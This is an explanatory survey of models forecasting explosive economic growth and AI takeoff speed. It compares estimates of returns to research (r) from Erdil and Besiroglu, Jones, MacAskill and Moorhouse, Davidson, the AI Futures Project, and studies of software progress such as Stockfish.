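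Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) derive the same condition another way in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. They add r to the returns to scale on all the inputs an economy can accumulate, meaning the percentage by which output rises when those inputs all rise by 1%. Growth is hyperbolic if the sum is above 1, so with an r of 0.32 the returns to scale must exceed 0.68. They think the true figure is well above 0.68, citing studies of present-day economies.

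The land share may not stay at 0.1, however. If machines are a poor substitute for land, rents rise as machines multiply, and μ rises with them. Growth stops accelerating once μ passes r, so a higher r lets acceleration last longer, even though it isn't needed to start it. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people have built on about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and that energy use could rise a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. With no gain in efficiency, there is enough land for output to rise somewhat less than a hundredfold, which would take about 16 years at 30% growth a year.

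### How much weight Erdil and Besiroglu put on returns to research

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine arguments against explosive growth, including that research might prove harder than expected. They judge it "very unlikely", which they define as a probability of 1% to 10%, that this alone would prevent growth of 30% a year. They concede that there is little evidence on the question, that current estimates of r may be too high, and that r may fall as technology advances.

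Their confidence comes from a second argument that requires no technological progress. They use an estimate that the human brain does about 10^15 calculations a second, and put the cost of matching hardware at roughly $15,000 per AI worker. If society invests 20% of its output in AI workers and other capital, the economy grows by 30% a year. That growth is explosive but not hyperbolic, and it does not depend on r.

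The argument's weak point is the price of computing. If matching a brain takes ten times as much computing as assumed, society would have to save its entire output to reach 30% growth. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that hardware prices have halved about every two and a half years, so a delay of a decade or so would make up the difference. They leave out the cost of the robots that physical work would require.

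Their proof also depends on how ideas enter production. In Bloom and colleagues' framework, better technology multiplies the output of every machine, so a large stock of machines can make up for slow progress in ideas. If production instead required ideas and machines in fixed proportions, r would have to exceed 0.5, and the economy-wide estimate of 0.32 would be too low. Economists usually assume that technology multiplies output, and the 0.32 estimate relies on the same assumption, but no one has tested it in an economy run by machines.

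Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. They consider a probability below 20% unreasonably low.

### What a reviewer objected to

The economist Benjamin Jones, a co-author of the 2017 paper on AI and growth, reviewed the report in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* and exchanged two rounds of letters with Davidson. Jones considered 30% growth very unlikely.

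Benjamin Jones first challenged Davidson's historical argument that since growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, it might do so again. Jones replied that the ratio depends on the starting point. If early growth was 0.03%, the increase was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In his view, history reliably shows only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument, but answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to rule out 3% growth.

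Benjamin Jones also asked what 30% annual growth would mean. Income would rise roughly a thousandfold in 25 years, while US income today is only about a hundred times what people need to survive. Airlines, pilots and others with a stake in the old equipment would resist, and governments already struggle with much slower change. Davidson thought this resistance could cause long delays but not a permanent halt, because a single region that allowed automation would outgrow the rest. Benjamin Jones accepted that a decade of such growth was easier to believe than a century of it.

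His central objection was about bottlenecks. In 2018 one farmer with a combine harvester brought in 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours, yet farming has shrunk from about half of the US economy to a couple of per cent. As people get better at making something, its price falls and the economy comes to consist of whatever is still hard to do. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but adding more of them would not get anyone across town faster.

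Benjamin Jones calculated that making half of all tasks infinitely productive would raise income by 50%, while Davidson got a fourfold rise. The estimates differ because the two made different assumptions about how easily cheap goods can substitute for scarce ones. Neither figure seems to count the gain from moving displaced workers to the remaining tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula does count it, and gives an eightfold rise under Davidson's assumption about substitution. This would still be a one-off gain, equal to about eight years of growth at 30%.

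If bottlenecks keep people essential to production, the upper rows of the table apply, and the economy-wide estimate of r, 0.32, is too low for explosive growth. Benjamin Jones expects such bottlenecks, so the estimate matters most if he is right.

He raised a similar concern about research itself. New theories need experiments, and if an AI system needed a larger particle collider, everyone would have to wait for it to be built. Time-consuming experiments act as a fixed factor in research, which reduces the r that applies to extra AI researchers. With a land share of 0.1, an r of 0.32 could fall by about two-thirds before growth stopped accelerating. That margin assumes that more thinking can partly make up for fewer experiments. If it can't, progress can go only as fast as the experiments, however many AI researchers there are.

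## MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast of compressed technological progress

Once machines do every job, growth in Davidson's model accelerates at almost any r. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a forecast that depends on r much more directly. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI will probably compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They think AI systems will likely contribute as much to research as all human researchers within twenty years, and that the decade would begin soon after.

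MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation covers only research. It doesn't require machines to run factories, and it doesn't let better technology increase the number of researchers. They assume a growth rate for research effort and use an economy-wide estimate of r to convert that growth into technological progress.

They use the idea production function with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4:

growth rate of A = θ · S^0.75 · A^(−2.4)

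MacAskill and Moorhouse take both λ and β from Bloom and colleagues, who lower their economy-wide β from 3.1 to 2.4 when λ is 0.75, so r is 0.31. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard this λ as cautious. With it, a hundred times as many researchers would speed up a year's work only about thirtyfold. They think λ could be closer to 1 for AI, because an AI workforce could grow without taking on less able researchers, the problem Ekerdt and Wu found.

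MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that in ordinary times research effort grows by 4% a year, which gives TFP growth of 1.25% a year. A century at that pace multiplies TFP by about 3.5, which is what they mean by a century of progress.

### Effort that grows fivefold every year

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort was growing about 25-fold a year when they wrote. Each year, efficiency gains let the same chips run about ten times as many copies of an equally capable system, and the stock of chips for running AI grew about 2.5-fold. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop getting larger, efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, and the stock of chips doubles each year. Effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive scenario, AI also speeds up its own software research, and effort grows 25-fold a year.

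MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the equation to the conservative scenario and find that TFP is about 50 times higher after ten years, equal to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. That figure is a little high. Calculating in one-year steps reproduces it, but each step uses the previous year's technology level and so understates how much harder ideas have become to find. If effort and technology rise continuously, the same equation gives a 33-fold rise, or about 280 years of progress. The first century's worth of progress takes about five and a half years.

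MacAskill and Moorhouse also estimate that fitting a century of technological progress into a decade would require research effort to rise 600-fold or somewhat more, roughly doubling every year. Without the yearly steps, the requirement is nearer 2,700-fold. Both figures are far below ten million, and their case rests mainly on this margin.

The fivefold rate assumes that when developers learn to train an equally good model with half the computing power, they can also run it with half the computing power. A footnote in the paper gives a less favourable rule for language models, under which training efficiency must rise fourfold to halve the computing power needed to run a model. Effort would then grow about 3.2-fold a year, and the decade would bring about 175 years of progress. However, the calculation counts only extra copies of the same system. Developers could use some of the gains to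 make each copy smarter, which MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to be worth more.

### The same r at different speeds

Over a long enough period, r alone determines how much technology gains from extra research. Over a decade, the gain also depends on λ, which determines how quickly it arrives. If research effort suddenly rose to 1,000 times its old path and stayed at that multiple, an r of 0.32 would eventually bring technology to 1,000^0.32, or about 9, times its old trend level, whatever the value of λ.

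The jump immediately multiplies the growth rate of technology by 1,000^λ, which is 1,000 if λ is 1 and about 32 if λ is 0.5. If technology was growing by 1.4% a year, it would then grow at a rate of 1,400% a year in the first case and about 44% in the second. Both rates then fall, because ideas get harder to find as technology improves. The table shows both cases, with β set so that r is 0.32 in each.

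| | λ = 1, β = 3.1 | λ = 0.5, β = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth rate just after the jump | 1,400% | 44% |
| Technology relative to trend after 1 year | 3.4 times | 1.4 times |
| After 10 years | 6.6 times | 3.5 times |
| After 50 years | 8.8 times | 7.1 times |
| In the end | 9.1 times | 9.1 times |

The record before the jump would not reveal which λ applied, since steady growth shows only r.

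In MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast, research effort rises steadily instead of jumping, so λ matters less. After a few years, technological growth settles at a rate that depends only on r and the growth of effort, which is about 65% a year in their scenario. The decade brings about 320 years of progress if λ is 1 and β is 3.1, and about 200 if λ is 0.5 and β falls to 1.8 to keep fitting Bloom and colleagues' data.

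### If progress rises only with the logarithm of effort

All of these versions assume that every doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same percentage. The evidence for this covers much less growth in effort than the forecast does. Research effort in Bloom and colleagues' US data rose 23-fold in 85 years. At fivefold growth a year, AI research effort would grow that much in under two years and then keep growing for another eight.

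MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an alternative in a footnote, which they credit to Philip Trammell. Researchers would first divide up the work that is easiest to do side by side. As their number grew, more and more of what remained would consist of steps that have to wait for earlier ones, such as experiments whose results decide what to try next. Progress would then follow the logarithm of effort:

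growth rate of A = θ · ln(S)

MacAskill and Moorhouse choose the units of S so that 1% more effort raises the growth rate by 0.75% today, just as in the main model. In the main model, every tenfold rise in effort multiplies the growth rate by 5.6 if technology is held fixed, whereas in the logarithmic model it adds about 2.6 percentage points. A ten-million-fold rise in effort therefore raises growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year in the logarithmic model.

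That is 13 times the starting rate, but growth reaches it only at the end of the decade, and passes ten times the starting rate only after about seven and a half years. The average speed-up over the decade is about sevenfold, which makes about 70 years of progress rather than the forecast century. This version also leaves out the effect of ideas getting harder to find. Including that effect, with a β of 2.4, reduces the total to somewhat under 40 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not work out these totals, but they concede that under the logarithmic equation the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear".

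The next table starts every version from growth of 1.25% a year and lets effort grow fivefold a year.

| Equation | TFP after ten years | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Power of effort, λ = 1, β = 3.1 | 54 times | 320 |
| Power of effort, λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 | 33 times | 280 |
| Power of effort, λ = 0.5, β = 1.8 | 12 times | 200 |
| Logarithm of effort, ideas get no harder | 2.4 times | 70 |
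| Logarithm of effort, β = 2.4 | 1.6 times | 40 |

Changing λ changes the result by a factor of 1.6, while changing the shape of the curve changes it by a factor of seven. Both shapes fit the twentieth-century data about equally well, because they are hard to tell apart over a 23-fold range. Even the last row implies technological progress at about four times the usual pace for ten years, which is far faster than anything in the record but less than a century of progress in a decade. The logarithm may also overstate the returns to research, because it rises without limit. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there is a ceiling on how much research effort can be useful at any given moment.

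### Laboratories and experiments

Research needs more than thought. It also takes equipment, physical labour and experiments, and AI will not multiply these ten million-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this as the main complication and model it by splitting research effort into two parts, cognitive work C and physical inputs P:

S = C^0.7 · P^0.3

The 0.7 is roughly the share of US research spending that goes to labour. With P fixed, raising the growth rate tenfold takes 3.7 times as much extra cognitive work as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a factor of ten to be safe, so they put the requirement for a century of progress in a decade at a 10,000-fold rise in cognitive work. The rise in their conservative scenario is a thousand times larger than that. If P stays fixed for the whole decade, their equation still gives about 170 years of progress.

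Under this formula, enough cognitive labor can make up for any shortage of laboratories. Benjamin Jones would disagree, because he expects slow experiments to hold back research.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer several answers to the objection that the need for experiments would limit progress. With so much cognitive work available, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing and analysing the most useful experiments. Simulations could replace some physical tests in fields such as materials science and robotics. The high value of experiments would also attract more money and workers, and later robots. And some fields, like mathematics and computer science, need few experiments, so they could advance fast enough to bring total progress to a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made none.

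The last answer does not fit the calibration well. Their equation forecasts TFP, and a sector that becomes very productive often shrinks as a share of the economy, as farming did. They acknowledge in a footnote that average progress across fields therefore does not translate directly into TFP. An enormous advance in mathematics could count as a century of discoveries and still add little to measured output. The argument about uneven progress thus supports a 33-fold rise in TFP less well than it supports their broader claim that society would have to cope with a flood of new ideas and inventions.

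### How much growth comes from research

Ege Erdil, whose work with Besiroglu supports explosive growth, doubts that research would be its main source. In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, he and Matthew Barnett write that reasoning is the smaller part of a researcher's job, which also requires acting independently over long periods, handling many kinds of material and keeping track of a great deal of context. AI that could do all this could do most other jobs too, they argue, and deploying it across the economy would be worth more than automating research alone.

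*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, a summary of the article with a reply, reports the article's estimate that research and development contributed only about 20% of US labour productivity growth since 1988. Much of the rest came from investment in machinery and from firms learning better methods from each other. This matters for the forecast because using an economy-wide r means assuming that research produces all TFP growth. If research produces only half of it, r falls to about 0.15, and MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade brings about 140 years of progress. If research's share is below about a third, the decade brings less than a century of progress. The share must be higher than 20%, because labour productivity also rises when workers get more machines, which TFP leaves out. But it could still be low enough to matter for the forecast.

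The reply mostly accepts this history but disputes the order of events. AI companies have a strong reason to automate their own research early, because they know the work well, pay high salaries for it and face few rules about who may do it. Military rivalry might push governments in the same direction. These are reasons to expect AI research effort to grow quickly, but they don't show how much that effort would raise TFP.

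In the LessWrong discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a reader objected that AI able to replace human researchers would surely improve itself too, so a forecast "without" self-improvement made little sense. Moorhouse answered that the forecast would hold even if AI never became smarter than people, since research effort would still grow much faster than the human workforce ever has. That follows from the equation, in which enough ordinary researchers can produce any amount of progress. Under the logarithmic version, it matters a good deal whether the new researchers are also better.

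Research effort could also grow more slowly than forecast. The web version of the paper, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, adds a warning that returns to scaling up training might "very plausibly" diminish markedly. The conservative scenario already allows for part of this by assuming no growth in training runs, but it still needs both efficiency and the number of chips to keep growing for ten years after AI matches human researchers. The two are linked, because investors who saw little improvement in the software would have less reason to keep buying chips. If effort grew twofold a year instead of fivefold, the main equation would give about 80 years of progress in the decade, and the logarithmic one, with ideas getting harder to find, about 25.

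## Davidson's 2023 compute-based takeoff model

MacAskill and Moorhouse assume a growth rate for AI research effort and work out how it would affect technology in general. Two years earlier, Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, had tried to derive the growth of AI itself from spending, chips and algorithms. For this he needed the returns to research in computer chips and AI software, which he estimated from each field's history. He estimated r at about 5.2 for chips and 1.25 for AI software, compared with 0.32 for the US economy.

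Davidson defines takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. Each task counts in proportion to what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms could profitably hand the task over after less than a year of adapting their software and routines, and that there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task now. He expects actual use of AI to lag behind what it could do. His median estimate for takeoff is about three years.

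### How the loop works

The ability of an AI system depends on the effective compute that developers use to train it, meaning physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. For the largest training run,

effective compute = efficiency of algorithms × calculations per dollar × dollars spent

Doubling the efficiency of the algorithms therefore has the same effect as doubling the number of chips.

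Davidson then links effective compute to the share of tasks that AI can do. His best guess is that full automation would take 10^36 calculations with the algorithms of 2020. He adapted this from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 *Bio Anchors* report, which used the human brain to estimate how much computing advanced AI would need. He puts 20% automation at 10^32 calculations, so effective compute has to rise 10,000-fold during takeoff, though he thought the increase could be anywhere from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold.

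Automation then feeds back into all three terms of the equation. AI does part of the research on algorithms and part of the research on chips, and it raises the output of the whole economy, which leaves more money for training. In the simplest version of the model, research effort is

S = L^(1−f) · C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that developers devote to research, and f is the automation share, the fraction of research tasks that AI does. Research effort, S, therefore grows at f times the growth rate of C plus (1 − f) times the growth rate of L. If C grows by 100% a year and f is a quarter, AI adds 25 percentage points a year to the growth of S, about as much as Davidson expects from hiring. (He compounds growth continuously, so 100% a year means a doubling every eight months.) Rising effective compute increases C, because the same chips can run more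 copies of the AI, and f, because bigger training runs produce AI that can do more tasks. Growth therefore speeds up as automation proceeds.

Davidson also assumes that governments and investors "wake up" and spend more once AI could automate about 6% of tasks. Spending on chip research then grows by 17% a year, up from about 4%, and spending on software research by 25%, up from 20%. The stock of chips doubles about every three years, and developers put a growing share of it into the largest training run. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where anyone can change these inputs. Epoch AI also coded the model and ran its simulations.

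### The returns to chip research

Adding up the idea production function over time gives a form that suits historical data. With λ at 1,

A = constant × R^(1/β)

R is the total research effort to date. Since r is λ/β, each doubling of R produces r doublings of technology. Dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of R gives an estimate of r. This doesn't require a balanced growth path, as dividing by the growth rate of yearly effort does. If a country keeps 100 researchers for fifty years, its cumulative effort still grows, so the ratio stays finite.

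Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* measures technology by the number of calculations per second that a dollar buys. It measures effort using Bloom and colleagues' figures for spending on semiconductor research, which Davidson extended beyond 2015 and adjusted for inflation.

| Chips and period | r | Yearly growth of calculations per dollar | Yearly growth of cumulative research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
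| All chips, 1970 to 2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |
| All chips, 1970 to 2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| All chips, 2008 to 2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| Graphics processors, 2006 to 2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson chose the last row because graphics processors are the chips used to train AI. The result is close to the r of 5 that Bloom and colleagues' transistor counts imply.

Davidson's fit combines performance growth for graphics processors with research spending for the whole semiconductor industry, about $70 billion a year when he wrote. If firms were shifting their research towards graphics processors, effort on those chips grew faster than 5.4% a year and the true r is lower. But Davidson also measured effort in dollars, not researchers. If researchers' pay rose 2% a year faster than prices, as he assumes elsewhere, the number of researchers that the money could hire grew by only about 3.4%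 a year, which gives a higher r of about 8. This figure may be more relevant, since AI systems would stand in for researchers.

Davidson uses r for 1/β alone and multiplies it by λ separately. But a lower λ raises the estimate of 1/β from the same data, so the product stays at 5.2.

The economy-wide estimate of r, 0.32, does not fit the past progress of chips. At that value, spending growth of 5.4% a year would have doubled calculations per dollar only once in 40 years, but they doubled about every two and a half years. Davidson lowers r by an equal step for each tenfold improvement in chips until it reaches zero at the physical limit. He notes that this captures the expectation that returns to chip research will eventually fall towards the economy-wide average of about a third.

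In Davidson's model, chip research could speed itself up without better software. Laboratories and equipment make up 30% of research input and thought makes up the rest, so progress accelerates if 0.7 × r is above 1. With an r of 5.2, the product is 3.6. The loop would still be slow, because a factory has to make each new design before anyone can run AI on it.

### The returns to software research

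The software figure rests on much weaker data. To measure progress, Davidson used an OpenAI study that found the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, which means efficiency grew at a rate of 52% a year. To measure effort, he used Tamay Besiroglu's counts of people who had published papers in three branches of machine learning, weighted by the average pay of scientists in each author's country. Adjusted for inflation, effort grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in research on graphs.

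Dividing 52% by the figure for computer vision gives an r of about 2.5. Davidson then halved this to 1.25, following *Bio Anchors*, because image tests give researchers quick, clear feedback, and progress would probably be slower on AI that could do everything.

On a fixed stock of chips, software progress accelerates if r is above 1, so the halving brings the estimate close to that threshold. If Davidson had used either of the other two branches for effort, r would have been 1.4 or 1.2 before the halving and 0.7 or 0.6 after it. But he suspected that the counts exaggerate how fast effort grew, partly because an author of a paper isn't a full-time researcher, and slower growth in effort would raise r. He concluded that a software-only acceleration was more likely than not. In his simulations he let r vary from 0.8 to 5.

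### What the two figures do to the forecast

Davidson also describes a simple version of the model without automation, which shows what each estimate contributes. Of the 10,000-fold rise in effective compute, developers can supply a factor of ten by putting a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. The remaining thousandfold has to come from better chips, better algorithms, and growth of 22% a year in the number of chips. In the next table, chips improve by 5.4% times the hardware r each year, and algorithms by 25% times the software r.

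| Hardware r | Software r | Growth of effective compute | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | 1.25 | 81% | 8.5 |
| 4.3 | 1.25 | 76% | 9.0 |
| 7.1 | 1.25 | 92% | 7.5 |
| 5.2 | 0.8 | 70% | 9.9 |
| 5.2 | 2.5 | 113% | 6.1 |
| 5.2 | 5 | 175% | 3.9 |
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 32% | 22 |

Varying the returns to hardware research across the full range of estimates changes the length of takeoff by a year and a half, while doing the same for software changes it by six years. Using the economy-wide estimate for both would lengthen takeoff to more than two decades.

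Davidson rounds the first row to about eight years. His full model adds some bottlenecks and gives 12 years without automation and five with it. Over 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs, the median is 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of runs range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. The median is below five years for two reasons. He discarded draws which implied that AI could already do more than 1% of the economy's tasks, and this removed many of the wide gaps. He also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work, in which case AI would speed up its own development before takeoff began. The median date for full automation was 2043.

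### Which inputs matter most

Davidson moved each input from a cautious to an aggressive value while holding the others still, and ranked the inputs by their effect on the length of takeoff. The computing needed for full automation had the largest effect, followed by the size of the gap, λ, the software returns, the relative ease of automating AI research, and substitution between tasks. Hardware returns, the best-measured of his research parameters, were not among the top seven.

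One reason is that growth in cumulative research spending lags growth in yearly spending. If growth in yearly spending on chip research jumped from 5% to 17%, growth in cumulative spending would take about eight years to reach even 10%, and by then a three-year takeoff would be over. λ ranks high because a low λ also delays the response when research effort suddenly grows faster.

In Davidson's model, if full automation needs less computing, it arrives sooner and takeoff is faster. When he lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 calculations to 10^31, the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2033 and the median takeoff shortened from 2.9 years to 1.7. In a blog post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he also gave his own probabilities, which allow for things the model leaves out. He put the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at about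 25%, or about 40% with the lower requirement. For a given requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff longer but brings full automation sooner, because weaker AI starts to help with research earlier.

Doubling the software r to 2.5 brings full automation forward by about three years and shortens takeoff. The seventh item on Davidson's list is how far developers can make up for a smaller training run by giving an AI system more time to think about each task. Allowing for this brings his best-guess date forward by about five years.

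Substitution determines how far abundant AI work can make up for scarce human work, which was the issue behind Benjamin Jones's bottlenecks. In Davidson's model the total gain from automating a share f, including the gain from moving people to the remaining tasks, cannot exceed

1 / (1 − f)^(1 − 1/ρ)

ρ (rho) measures how easily one task can replace another, and is negative when tasks are poor substitutes. His guess of −0.5 makes the exponent 3, so automating half of the tasks raises output at most eightfold, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula. With a ρ of −1 the most it could do is quadruple output. He describes the evidence for his value as only weakly relevant.

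### Objections from readers

Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote most of the description of the framework in Davidson's blog post, recommended a software r of 2.5 because the data give that value before the halving. He also preferred a requirement of 3 × 10^29 calculations and a gap of 100. With all three changes, AI would do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway growth would begin in mid-2028. Most of the change in date must come from the lower requirement, which is more than three million times smaller than Davidson's, since the higher r alone makes the date only about three years earlier.

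*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer's published comments, is most critical of the evidence for the gap. Davidson had drawn partly on how performance in a single field, such as Go, improves with more computing. The reviewer replied that the gap depends on the distance between the easiest and hardest paid tasks, and that AI had passed the best people in some fields before it was of any use in others. The reviewer also argued that several of Davidson's other sources give only a minimum for the gap, so he should have given most weight to the largest instead of averaging them. If the reviewer is right, takeoff would be slower than the model predicts.

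If another of the reviewer's objections is right, 1.25 may be too low for software. Davidson treats a better algorithm as a fixed multiplier on computing power, but the reviewer cited experiments in which the advantage of the transformer, the design behind current language models, over an older type of language network grew with the size of the training run. If that pattern held from 10^24 calculations up to 10^36, the advantage would grow about 150-fold. An r estimated from small image-recognition systems would then miss much of the gain, whereas Davidson halved his estimate because he thought it was too high.

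The reviewer also doubted the ranking of inputs. Changing one input at a time shows its effect only when all the others are at their default values, and software returns might matter more or less if full automation needed much less computing. Averaging each effect over many settings of the other inputs would address this. The model had not been tested against the past either, so the reviewer suggested starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade.

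### How the AI Futures Project replaced these inputs

Davidson's default settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year before the wake-up, but later measurements put the growth at about twelvefold a year. One update of the model used the faster rate and also lowered the requirement for full automation to about 10^32 calculations, because AI could by then do perhaps 1% to 10% of AI research tasks. With these changes, neither of which involves the returns to chip research, full automation arrives around 2030.

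In December 2025, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published a new model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* credits Davidson's approach but replaces most of its inputs.

| | Davidson, 2023 | AI Futures Project, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing needed for advanced AI | Comparison with the human brain | Extrapolation of test results on coding tasks |
| What AI automates | A growing share of all tasks | Coding first, then research taste |
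| Condition for software to speed itself up | r above 1 | Research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find |
| Chip research | r of 5.2, partly automated | Left out |

The test results come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures the length of a software task by how long a skilled person would need to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half of the time. The forecasters extend the trend in these lengths to the point where AI could do all of a leading company's coding. They argue that such results are better evidence than comparisons with the brain, but concede that trends in test scores sometimes break and that tests only roughly represent real work.

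"Research taste" means skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. The forecasters focus on it because they expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to limit the value of faster coding. A simplified calculation relates taste to r. Suppose that each 1% gain in software makes experiments m% more valuable. On a fixed stock of chips, research effort then rises in proportion to A^m, and the idea production function becomes

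growth rate of A = θ · A^(λm − β)

Growth speeds up if λm > β, or equivalently if m × r > 1. When better software only allows more copies of the same researcher, m is 1 and the condition becomes r > 1. Accounting for taste therefore requires forecasters to estimate m as well as r. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that only some of its inputs are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

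The new model's median date for full automation of coding was about 2032, three to five years later than in the group's previous model, mostly because the forecasters expected less help from AI before coding is fully automated. One of them, Eli Lifland, then adjusted the results for what the model leaves out. He gave a 30% chance that AI would go from fully automated coding to far surpassing the best people at nearly every cognitive task within a year, and a 60% chance within three years. The model's figure for three years was 43%. He raised it partly because the model omits the automation of chip research and production, the part of the feedback loop for which Davidson had the longest record.

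## Models of AI software improving itself

Davidson's 2023 model let chips, spending and software grow together. In their March 2025 report, Eth and Davidson consider software progress alone, assuming the stock of chips stops growing once AI can do all AI research. Progress then accelerates if r for software is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. They call the accelerating case a "software intelligence explosion".

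Progress could be fast for a while whether r is below or above 1. If AI researchers double the quality of their own software in the first month and r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software then improves about thirtyfold in the first year. Eth and Davidson put this in the same range as recent yearly progress from software and chips together. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. They guess from the historical record that r is between 1 and 4, but lower this to about 0.5 to 2 because past researchers had more computing power every year.

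### What chess programs reveal about r

Most of the evidence comes from Erdil and colleagues, who fitted the idea production function to five kinds of software. Their best data are on Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers submit proposed changes to an online testing system. Running Stockfish for twice as long adds about 99 Elo points, a measure of chess strength, so a set of code changes that adds 99 points at the same running time doubles its efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day, and had 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024.

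Stockfish gives cleaner estimates than other fields because its research effort and efficiency did not rise in step. In Bloom and colleagues' US data, the two have a correlation of 0.974, so 66 years of data are about as useful for separating λ from β as three years of uncorrelated data. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero in the US data, which would mean that measured research effort had no effect on TFP. They could rule it out for Stockfish, where a result that strong would occur by chance about four times in a thousand if λ were zero.

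They used maximum likelihood, which finds the values of λ and β that make the observed record most probable. Their version allows for random variation and sudden jumps, because Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when its developers added a small neural network to judge positions. The best fit has a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. So r is probably less than 1, but a value slightly above 1 would also fit.

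The simple ratio of growth rates is 2.4, much higher than the r of 0.83, because Stockfish was far from a balanced growth path. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. At an r of 0.83, that growth in testing could sustain efficiency growth of only 19% a year, and the rest came from easy early gains.

The estimate has two weaknesses. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, so progress may partly cause effort, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this. Tests also use computer time, so counting them measures human thought and computing power together, which matters a great deal in a scenario where only thought becomes abundant.

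For the other four fields, the researchers had only the average rate of progress over the whole period, and they measured effort by counting the people who had written relevant papers. They used Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data. Before seeing any data, they gave r a 90% chance of being between 0.03 and 37.

| Field | Years | Central estimate of r | 90% range | Simple ratio |
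|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 0.83 | about 0.6–1.1 | 2.4 |
| Image recognition, computing needed for training | 2012–2022 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Learning by trial and error, data needed | 2015–2019 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 1997–2018 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming (optimisation under constraints) | 1998–2018 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

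A single growth rate can greatly narrow the range of estimates, but it can't show whether the equation fits the field. Some of the rates are also rough. The rate for logic puzzles combines the rule of thumb that hardware efficiency doubles every two years with another paper's remark that algorithms had improved at least as much as hardware.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary for general readers, gives Stockfish the most weight because its data are the best. Eth and Davidson prefer image recognition because it relies on deep learning, the method behind current AI systems. The image recognition data measure the compute needed to train a system, while the feedback loop depends on the compute needed to run one. Eth and Davidson respond that OpenAI found the two falling at almost the same pace, with training compute halving every 16 months and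 running compute every 15.

The five fields don't include language modelling, which is the most relevant. The computing needed to train a language model of a given ability halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, but the effort behind that progress is hard to measure. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of the returns to research for language models, some above 1 and some below, and describes the available measures of effort and progress as very imperfect. Later work looks for better measures in AI companies' own accounts.

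### From 1.4 to 1.2 by way of 4

In August 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden built a numerical model of the question for Forethought, a research organisation. They start from the image recognition estimate of r and adjust it five times.

| Step | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also allows smarter AI | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve AI after its main training | 4 |
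| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines that open up new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Ideas get harder to find by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The doubling in the second row comes from Davidson and Houlden's definition of software progress, which converts every improvement into the number of extra copies of the AI that would be equally useful. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that a doubling of training efficiency is worth about 1.7 doublings of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. The cut from 3 to 1.7 comes from comparing two measures of progress in image recognition. Efficiency doubles every 9 months by Epoch AI's measure and every 16 months by OpenAI's, which holds performance fixed.

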